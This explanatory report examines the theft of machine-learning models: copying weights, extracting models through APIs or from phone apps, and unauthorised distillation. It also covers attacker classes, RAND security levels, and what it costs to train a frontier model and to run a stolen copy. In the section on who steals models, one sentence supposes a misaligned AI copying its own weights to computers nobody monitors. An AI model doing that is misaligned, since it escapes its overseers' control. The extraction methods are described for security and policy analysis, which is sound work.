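# What Is Lost When a Machine-Learning Model Is Stolen: Money, National Security and the Cost of the Original

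## What a trained model is and the ways it can be stolen

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples, rather than from rules a programmer writes one by one, as in ordinary software. The programmer writes a general formula with a great many adjustable numbers, and a training program tunes those numbers until the formula gives good answers on the examples. The tuned numbers are called the model's weights. Running the finished formula on new material, such as a photograph or a typed question, is called inference. Chatbots, spam filters and the targeting software in some drones work this way.

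An imaginary factory casts metal housings for pumps, and some of the housings crack as they cool. The firm photographs 50,000 of them and pays inspectors to label each picture "sound" or "cracked". Its engineers choose a formula with five million weights and set them to random values, so at first its results are no better than chance. The training program runs a batch of photographs through the formula and compares the results with the inspectors' labels. For each weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the errors, then moves the weight a little in that direction. After many thousands of rounds, the formula labels most photographs correctly, including some that the engineers kept out of training. The engineers then stop training and save the five million weights. At four bytes each, they fill a 20-megabyte file, about the size of a handful of phone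 pictures.

Nobody could read a rule about cracks out of that file, yet all the photographing, labelling and engineering went into it. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in a 2024 report on protecting weights that weights stem from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and called them a developer's "crown jewels". RAND was writing about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, whose files are much bigger. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts a leading model at several terabytes, or several thousand gigabytes, which makes it hard but possible to smuggle out of a company's network.

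Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. A crack detector whose weights have been copied works as well as it did before, and its owner may never learn of the theft. Unlike a factory that has had a lathe stolen, the owner still has the model and has lost only exclusivity, which is hard to price.

### What a thief can take

Stealing the weights gives a thief more of the model than any other kind of theft. Whoever copies them from a frontier developer gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work and the "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars" that Toner says go into training, and can alter the model at will. The thief does not get the training data, the computers or most of the developer's methods. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, Banerjee thinks the file reveals the model's architecture (the layout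 of the formula) and little else about how to build the next one. The weights are a list of numbers and will not run without code that puts each number in its place. People who talk about stealing weights usually mean the weights plus that code.

An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour without obtaining its file. Many owners sell access through an API, an online interface that accepts a customer's question and returns the model's answer. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker submits unlabelled examples, records the answers, and trains a substitute model on the resulting pairs. The attacker gets an imitation of the model but not its original weights or training data.

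A substitute can be judged by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right, or by its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose the pump firm's detector judges 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and a substitute is right on 930 and agrees with the original on 960. The substitute's accuracy is 93% and its fidelity 96%, and it repeats 40 of the original's 50 mistakes.

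Distillation, as the term is mostly used for today's language models, means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and Google makes its light Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models this way. Toner holds that distillation "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale", because training on answers lets an imitator shorten or skip some stages of the work but not all of them. Whether unauthorised distillation is theft is disputed. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, writes in Just Security of "theft via distillation", while the American companies that reported unauthorised distillation campaigns classed them as breaches of their terms of service.

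*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines know-how as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve an AI system. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen the core of that method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every large language model they trained afterwards. Unlike stolen weights, which can be used at once, stolen know-how is useful only to a thief with the computers, data and engineers to build models.

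Know-how also leaks more easily, because the same training recipe may sit in code, in a design document and in the heads of the people who wrote it, and such a secret can fit into one sentence. In the pump factory, it might be the lamp angle that reveals hairline cracks. In 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), people familiar with the breach do not believe that it exposed training data or algorithms. Toner nonetheless classes the stolen details as algorithmic secrets. Both descriptions can be true if the intruder read conversations about methods but never reached the code. Training data can also be stolen separately. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies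 training datasets to leading American developers.

Finally, some companies ship the model inside the product. The pump firm might put its detector in the camera above the production line, so that it works without a network connection. Engineers train such a model on large machines and compress it to fit the device. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a survey of attacks on such models, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone with physical access can copy the complete model from storage. Researchers in one study they cover searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. The thief gets the finished small model, but not the training data or any larger model the engineers derived it from. More elaborate methods, such as reading a model from a running device's memory, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

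Models are easy to steal from phone apps, but the evidence from drones captured in the war in Ukraine is more mixed. CSIS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that Ukrainian analysts took apart intercepted Russian V2U drones and found no parts for an operator's control link, but did find an onboard computer powerful enough to run AI software for perception and decisions. Finding that computer is not the same as obtaining a copy of the model. Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply roads. They learned how to reproduce the airframe but did not get the software that makes the drone effective, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, which relays the outlet Defense Express. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled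 Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian makers train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain and replace them as conditions at the front change. Even a successful copy may therefore soon be outdated, since a captured drone holds only the version installed when it was lost.

### Who steals models

Thieves differ in resources as well as motive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rank them on an older RAND scale, which is also the basis of RAND's security levels for developers. The lowest level is a lone amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. A criminal syndicate, in between, has about ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. The highest level is a leading state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 specialists, years of preparation and up to $1 billion.

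Criminals want money and may not care much about what they steal. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP broke into the French developer Mistral AI and took about 450 code repositories, some five gigabytes of internal source code for training, testing and delivering models. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group asked for about $25,000 and threatened to publish everything if no buyer came forward. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) records that Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

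Competitors want to save time and money. The largest accusation of this sort is in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and conclude that distilling American models gave such companies much shorter development times and lower training costs. They consider distillation a legitimate technique but these campaigns malicious. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which makes it harder to separate competitors from the state.

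Insiders have little money or equipment, but they already have access to the building. RAND ranks them with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips, while working at the company in 2022 and 2023. An insider may act out of grievance, for money, or because an outsider has bribed, blackmailed or seduced them. Some have no illicit aim and just carry what they know to their next employer. Banerjee adds ideologues, who post the model online because they believe everyone should have it.

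States want capability, sometimes before anyone else has it. Banerjee finds state theft most plausible for a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. If that model speeds up AI research, a lagging country that copies it can speed up its own. A state could also retrain a stolen model to remove safeguards against uses such as mass surveillance or weapons work. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since a misaligned system could copy its own weights to computers where nobody is monitoring it.

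### Build cost, the owner's loss and the thief's gain

News reports of a theft tend to give one large figure, often what the model cost to make. That cost doesn't measure what the owner loses or what the thief gains, and in the pump factory example all three amounts differ.

Suppose the firm spent $400,000 building the detector: $100,000 on labelling, $280,000 on its engineers and $20,000 on computing. A rival foundry then copies the file. The firm's own detector still works, but the firm spends $30,000 on an investigation and better security, and loses a contract worth $60,000 in profit to the rival once the rival's castings become as reliable. Its total loss is $90,000. The rival would otherwise have spent $400,000 on its own detector, but spends only $100,000 adapting the stolen one to its cameras. It saves $300,000 and makes $60,000 on the contract, so it comes out $360,000 ahead, minus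 whatever the theft cost.

In a second case, the firm licenses the same detector to other foundries for $80,000 a year each, and a disgruntled employee posts the file online. Four customers cancel licences that had three years left. The owner loses $960,000 in fees, more than twice what the detector cost to build, and the thief earns nothing. The $400,000 build cost is the same in both cases because the firm had spent it before the theft.

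The cost of building a model still matters, though less directly. A rival who could have built an equivalent model gains at most the cost of building one today, plus the value of having it sooner. For language models, that replacement cost can fall fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing cost falls to an eighth in two years. This limit on the gain doesn't apply to a thief who could never have built the model, because the alternative was to go without it.

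For frontier models, the thief's gain is the least certain of these sums. Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because a company like OpenAI has far more computing capacity and can charge less. Banerjee guesses that other governments might pay $100 million or more for the file, but perhaps not if an open-weight model, which anybody may download, is only a couple of months behind. TeamPCP's $25,000 is hardly a better measure, because it reflects what the sellers hoped to get in a hurry, not what Mistral had spent on the code or what a well-equipped rival could have done with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to put a price on the theft of any particular insight.

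Model theft can also harm third parties. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a guide for developers, warns that attackers can search a copied model for weaknesses before they try the original. A dishonest supplier of castings could test its rejects on a copy of the pump firm's detector until it knew which cracks the detector misses, and then ship castings with those cracks. If a pump made with one of them burst, the buyer would bear the loss.

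## What it costs to build the original

The pump firm spent its $400,000 on labels, engineers and computing. A frontier developer pays for the same things on a far larger scale, and for several others. Before it commits to a large model, it runs experiments at various sizes to learn which methods work. Some of its runs fail or produce a model that it never releases. It buys data from suppliers such as Mercor, and it uses existing models to write practice problems, solutions and documents for the new one, which the industry calls synthetic data. The final training run produces the released model. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, code or images, and ends with refinement, in which the developer trains the model further on good answers, people's ratings or problems that a program can grade.

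Outsiders can estimate the cost of the final training run fairly well, but other development costs only roughly. The figures people quote for training a frontier model therefore often cover only the final run.

### Pricing one training run

Training consists of arithmetic, and outsiders can often estimate how many operations (additions and multiplications) a run took. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and money behind AI, has a formula for turning that number into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set it out for Epoch:

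cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The bracket is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Peak speed is the number of operations per second the chip could perform if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Dividing the total operations by the bracket gives the number of chip-hours, which the last step multiplies by the rent.

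A hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $802 million on Nvidia's H800, a data-centre chip, at $2 per chip-hour. The H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would need about 401 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would take about 167 days.

The utilisation and the rent are both uncertain. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training on the H800 and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The 35% used above is therefore optimistic, though less so for the H100, which has the same peak speed but better memory and faster connections. The hypothetical run costs about $600 million with the best values in both ranges and $2.8 billion with the worst. Arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers would reduce the cost because it raises the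 chip's peak speed to 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second. A developer that could train the whole model this way, at the original 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, would pay about $525 million.

The rent also depends on how far ahead the developer books. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A rival that wanted to rebuild a model quickly would probably pay the higher price too.

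A developer that doesn't rent chips has to buy and house them. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. One training run uses part of such a site for some months, and the same chips can then serve customers or train the next model. Pricing the run by the hour therefore counts only its share of the site's cost.

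Refinement can cost far more per operation than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of refinement, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference and uses less of the chips' capacity than training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their study and 1 to 10% in its appendix. If a tenth of the operations in the hypothetical run were reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, that tenth would cost $562 million, the other nine tenths $722 million, and the whole run $1.28 billion. Pricing every operation as pre-training would understate the total by more than a third.

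### What the price of one run leaves out

In 2025 Epoch estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu used those disclosures to repeat the analysis for both companies.

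They compared each company's spending over twelve months with the estimated cost of the final runs of all the models it released in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later. The spending period ended in September 2025 for MiniMax and in June 2025 for Z.ai. They used the later window for releases because a developer pays for computing some months before a release. They estimated the cost of the runs with the formula. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and rent, and for the number of operations where a company had disclosed too little.

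Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in research compute spending, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. At all three companies, most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work that never became a released model.

The exact shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to 12.2%, though that is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only fees paid to outside computing suppliers, not hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments,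 when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Still, none of these details changes the main finding. If Denain and Wu had underestimated MiniMax's final runs by half, those runs would still have taken less than half of the money.

Suppose the $802 million run was its developer's only final run that year. Not counting salaries, the developer would have spent about $8.4 billion on research compute if the run took the same share of that spending as OpenAI's final runs did, or $3.5 billion if the share matched MiniMax's.

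For salaries, Epoch AI has a separate breakdown of all the spending at three companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | counted under staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

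The two Chinese columns come from listing documents. Anthropic's column rests on press reports of the company's own projections from December 2025, and Epoch calls it somewhat speculative. MiniMax's research compute for nine months here is about the same as Denain and Wu's study reports for twelve, so the two must count it differently. Staff cost about a third as much as research compute at MiniMax and two fifths as much at Z.ai, but those figures cover all employees, including those not involved in building models. None of the columns has a line for bought data, and it is hard to tell from public figures how much a frontier developer spends on it.

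Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from audited documents that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. If Epoch is right that $5 billion of this went to compute, about $2.8 billion went to researchers, data and everything else. By this rough estimate, total research and development spending was nearly sixteen times the cost of the final training runs.

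### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend now

OpenAI's research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, nearly two and a half times as much as in 2024. Its total costs in 2025 were $34 billion. The company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion of the research money, and Zitron believes most of this was for training models. It paid Microsoft another $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, the accounting category for what a company spends on delivering its product.

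The only figure for OpenAI's research compute in 2026 is second-hand. Claw Times, a small news site, puts it at roughly $30 billion and credits Digital Today, a Korean outlet, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report on documents OpenAI had shown to investors. Digital Today itself gives OpenAI's forecast for 2028, which is $121 billion. If the $30 billion is right, OpenAI is spending about 50% more on research compute in 2026 than it spent on all of its research in 2025.

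Anthropic's figures for 2026 are better documented but less useful here, because they combine the cost of training with the cost of serving customers. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $9.863 billion in the third quarter and $18.808 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile based on the company's filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute was already the company's largest operating expense in the second quarter, at $5.6 billion. In the third quarter it made up more than half of operating expenses, which totaled $17.5 billion according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

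About 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research, according to Epoch's breakdown. At the same share, research would account for roughly $11 billion of the nine-month total, but use of Anthropic's models has grown so much since then that the true share could well be lower.

The largest published figures are for planned spending. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some payments due as late as 2045. Sacra puts the amount due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 at $69.8 billion. OpenAI told prospective partners in July that it would need about $856 billion of compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February it had given investors a target of around $600 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that part of the gap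 may be a matter of definition, since the February figure covered compute and the July figure also included infrastructure. These sums will pay for many models and for answering users' questions, so any one of them would badly overstate the cost of a single model, just as the price of a single training run badly understates it.

### Assigning the cost to one model

Even a developer with full access to its own accounts would struggle to say what one of its models cost, because its models share research. A hypothetical laboratory spends $5 billion on research compute in a year and releases three models. Their final training runs cost $300 million, $150 million and $50 million, and the other $4.5 billion goes to experiments, synthetic data and failed runs that served all three. If the accountants divide the shared research equally, the largest model cost $1.8 billion. If they divide it in proportion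 to the final runs, it cost $3 billion. If they leave it out, the model cost $300 million. By the same three methods, the smallest model cost $1.55 billion, $500 million and $50 million respectively.

In practice, costs are harder to assign to a single model. A developer often trains one large base model and refines it into several products, so part of the final run is a shared cost. Denain and Wu count the base only once when a company releases both it and a refined version. Some of a year's experiments also go towards models that won't appear until the next year, and a failed run may be the reason a later one succeeds.

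Each way of dividing the costs suits a different purpose. A laboratory that wants to know what it would have saved by dropping its largest model should count the $300 million plus the cost of any experiments that served only that model. An outsider who wants to build the same model from scratch would need more than $300 million, because the laboratory used the shared experiments to learn what to put into the final run. The outsider would have to repeat much of that work or learn the results some other way.

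### What it would cost to build the model again

The replacement cost for an outsider falls every year. Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, and better chips do more operations per dollar of rent.

Every eight months, better methods halve the cost of repeating a training run, according to a figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, an $800 million run would cost about $283 million to repeat after one year and $100 million after two.

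This leaves out progress in chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs are plummeting as chips and software become more efficient, but gives no rate. If, for illustration, the price of an operation fell by a quarter each year, the repeat would cost about $212 million after one year and $56 million after two.

The true figures could also be higher. The eight-month rate is an average over a period that ended in 2023, and it may not hold for 2026 models. If the halving took a year, the repeat would cost $400 million after one year and $200 million after two, before any change in the price of chips. Demand can also push up rents, as Anthropic's expensive short-term compute shows, and the cost of the repeat would rise in proportion. The calculation also assumes that whoever rebuilds the model knows the better methods. Developers keep some of these secret, so costs may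 fall more slowly for a company working only from published research.

The fall applies to the final run, which is the smaller part of the original bill. The experiments make up the larger part, and they cost a follower less because it can skip some of them. It can read the leaders' papers, hire people who have heard what worked, study how a finished model behaves, or train on that model's answers (distillation). Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. If followers save this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than of a leader's. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's. They regard the question as open because they compared only three companies and the margins of error are wide. A follower that could skip every experiment would save about 90% of the research compute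 in OpenAI's case, but nobody has measured how much of that a real follower saves.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. So a company that waits two years to repeat the $800 million run for $100 million ends up with a two-year-old model, while its competitors are spending nine to sixteen times as much on compute as they were when the original came out. A stolen file also loses value over those two years, because the cost of the training run it saves the thief falls from $800 million to $100 million.

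### Small specialised models

The costs are distributed differently for a small model such as the pump firm's detector. If each photograph takes 2.5 × 10^11 operations every time the training program uses it, and the program goes through all 50,000 photographs 100 times, the final run takes 1.25 × 10^18 operations. That is almost exactly one chip-hour in the formula, which costs $2. Even if the chip ran at only 5% of its peak speed, the run would cost $14. The rest of the firm's $20,000 for computing went on a workstation, storage and a long series of trial runs.

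The inspectors' labels cost $100,000, or $2 for each photograph of a housing. The final training run also costs $2. The engineers cost $280,000. An estimate based on computing operations gives a fair idea of at least one layer of a frontier model's cost, but it is useless here.

The replacement cost hardly falls either, because inspectors and engineers don't get cheaper the way computing does. If the whole $20,000 for computing halved every eight months, it would be $2,500 after two years, and the detector would still cost $382,500 to rebuild, about 4% less. A general-purpose model that could label the photographs would change this estimate, but somebody would first have to check its labels against real cracks.

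For some small models, the scarce input is data that a newcomer cannot buy quickly. If one housing in 200 cracks, a foundry has to cast a million housings to collect 5,000 pictures of cracked ones. At 200,000 housings a year, that takes five years, unless another foundry will sell its pictures or synthetic ones prove good enough.

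## Copying the weights and putting the copy to use

A thief who copies the finished file skips the labelling, the experiments and the years of collecting pictures of cracked housings, but still has to pay for the theft and for running the copy. With a frontier model, running the copy can cost much more than stealing it.

### What a theft costs the thief

The scale of attackers in the first section comes from RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights. The full scale has five classes, and RAND pairs each with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop the first three classes.

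| Attackers | People | Time | Budget, up to | Level that would probably stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional hackers after easy targets | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates, and insiders | 10 | several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| State agencies on a standard operation | 100 | a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| Leading states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | SL5 |

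The budgets cover only what the attacker spends on this one operation. Split among a hundred people working for a year, $10 million is $100,000 each, which would barely cover their salaries. RAND assumes that the agency already has a vast infrastructure, legal cover and the means to intercept communications. It probably also has a stock of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost. A state that used the flaw in ten operations would spend $50,000 per operation.

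Some states spend less to obtain software flaws. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, pointed to a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government. Nevo said the government hands them to its hacking units.

The hypothetical training run in the previous section cost $802 million, and its developer spent about $8.4 billion on research compute that year if it divided its money as OpenAI did. A $10 million theft would cost about 1.2% as much as the training run and 0.1% as much as the research compute. If one operation in five succeeded, a successful theft would cost $50 million on average, or 6% of the cost of the training run. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of this size a year,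 so they could try again. Banerjee suspects that a thief may get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but wouldn't be surprised if the thief got many.

A $1 billion operation is a worse bargain because it costs more than the training run, though only about an eighth as much as the research compute. A state that had the chips and the methods might do better to train its own model, especially if it could wait, since the run would cost only $100 million after two years if its cost kept halving every eight months. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, describes a general pattern in which the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, and more actors have a reason to acquire it. Spending $1 billion on a theft makes most sense if the state can't build the model or can't wait for it. Few states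 could pay that much. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on all its cyber operations.

The cheapest way to steal the weights may be to bribe an employee. Nevo imagines a chief executive who lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% confident that each of them won't steal the file. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. With 20 employees it would be 33%. Nevo chose the 98% as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. At 99.9%, the chance of a leak among 50 people drops to 5%. The calculation also assumes that each employee's honesty is independent of the others'. Still, it explains why some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

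### How well developers guard their weights

SL1 consists mostly of standard commercial security products, and SL2 consists mostly of basic security practices applied properly everywhere. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and rewards outsiders who find security flaws in its systems. SL3 is the first level that takes insiders into account. Few people can access the weights, and they work with the model through software that makes the file hard to copy. The developer must expect some defences to fail, so it needs two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

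SL4 adds a limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit relies on a model's answers being much smaller than the file containing its weights. A server limited to 100,000 bytes a second could send about 25,000 tokens of text each second (a token is a word or part of one), but would take 231 days to send a two-terabyte file. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and harmless to ordinary customers, while others expected them to fail and to hinder everyone.

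At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 yet and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

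OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times article of 4 December 2026 that cites security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the account (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither is fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories' security spending does not match what they say about the risks.

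Anthropic disputes the rating, saying that RAND carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force, because an outsider can't easily check how many people may read the weights or how many layers of defence protect them, and could rate the company too high or too low. But Anthropic's description of its own security is close to the rating. Faisal quotes Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, as calling sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, including senior researchers, so a developer that excludes sophisticated insiders seems to fall a little short of it.

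Both companies have signalled that they want to improve their security. Anthropic says it is investing heavily in it. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that AI laboratories are recruiting from the US intelligence services and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. RAND lists experience with intelligence agencies among the requirements for SL4. The hardware requirements will probably take longer to meet because they may force a developer to change its data-centre setup.

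If the rating is right, the least-resourced outside attacker that these companies can't reliably stop is a state agency with 100 people, a year and a budget of up to $10 million.

### Running the copy

A rival foundry that copies the pump firm's 20-megabyte detector can run it on an office computer the same afternoon. To run a stolen frontier model, a thief also needs the architecture, people who understand machine learning, and a lot of chips. RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Nevo calls such obstacles "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

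The thief then has the whole model and doesn't need the owner's API, so the owner can't see what the thief asks it, limit how much the thief uses it or cut off access. The thief can also train it further, for example to teach it a new language or remove its safeguards.

RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), so processing a 100,000-word book would cost less than 67 cents. But that price per token depends on keeping the chips busy, usually by sharing them among many customers. A thief with a private copy has to pay for the chips even when nobody is using the model.

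If the stolen model has two trillion weights of one byte each, the file takes up two terabytes. The H800, the chip used in the previous section's training run, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the weights. In practice the model needs perhaps 32, because it also needs memory for the text it is working on. At $2 per chip-hour, 32 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Even a single user needs all of them, because the entire model must be in memory before it can answer a question.

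Serving more users takes more copies of the model. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one uses a twentieth of its weights, or 100 billion, at roughly two operations per weight, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. A chip running at 10% of its peak speed would then process about 495 tokens a second, and a set of 32 chips about 15,800.

| | Tokens a day | Chips | Rent a year |
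|---|---|---|---|
| One user | anything up to the capacity of one set | 32 | $560,000 |
| A ministry with 20,000 staff, each using 50,000 tokens a day | 1 billion | 160 | $2.8 million |
| A mass market of 100 million people, each using 20,000 tokens a day | 2 trillion | 94,000 | $1.6 billion |

These numbers are based on peak use at twice the average rate and an eight-hour day at the ministry. They could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. At RAND's figure of half a cent, serving the mass market would cost up to $3.65 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's inference compute cost $2.7 billion in 2025, so the order of magnitude is about right. A thief could halve the number of chips needed for a single user by storing each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality. The ministry's bill depends mostly on what its staff do with the model. If they had it work on long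 tasks by itself and used 100 times as many tokens, they would need about 14,000 chips, at $246 million a year.

The mass market's 94,000 chips are nearly as many as the 100,000 that could train the $802 million model from scratch in 167 days. A thief with that many chips could have trained a model instead, given the methods and the data. The ministry's 160 chips would need 286 years for the same training. Stolen weights are therefore much more useful to somebody with a few hundred chips, who could never have made them, than to a rival with a large data centre.

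### What the file does not contain

A stolen copy stops improving unless the thief can train it further, while the original's owner fixes faults, adds abilities and releases a successor. The thief could come back for each new version, but would risk getting caught each time. How much this matters depends on what the thief wants the model for. Nevo concedes that a newer model reduces the value of an old one in a contest between countries, but thinks a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been without it. A newer model makes no difference to someone who wants to do a particular kind of harm and already has a model good enough for it.

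The file also lacks most of the know-how behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this know-how includes methods for running a finished model cheaply and the surrounding software that improves its results. Owners therefore often get more out of the same weights than a thief would. In the calculation above, a thief who managed only 3% of the chips' peak speed, rather than 10%, would need about 312,000 chips for the mass market and pay $5.5 billion a year. At the same 3%, the ministry would need 480 chips and pay $8.4 million a year.

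Training know-how matters most to a thief who wants to build the next model. At the eight-month halving rate, better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance to about a third each year. A thief whose methods were a year behind the owner's would need about three times as much computing to train an equally good successor, which would raise the cost of the $802 million run to about $2.4 billion. This probably overstates the handicap, because researchers publish many of their methods and others rediscover them.

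DeepSeek, one of the Chinese developers that the US agencies accused of distillation, trained its V3 and R1 models with roughly a tenth of the computing and money used for leading American models, yet they were competitive with those models on several benchmarks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the savings at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run, but this excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

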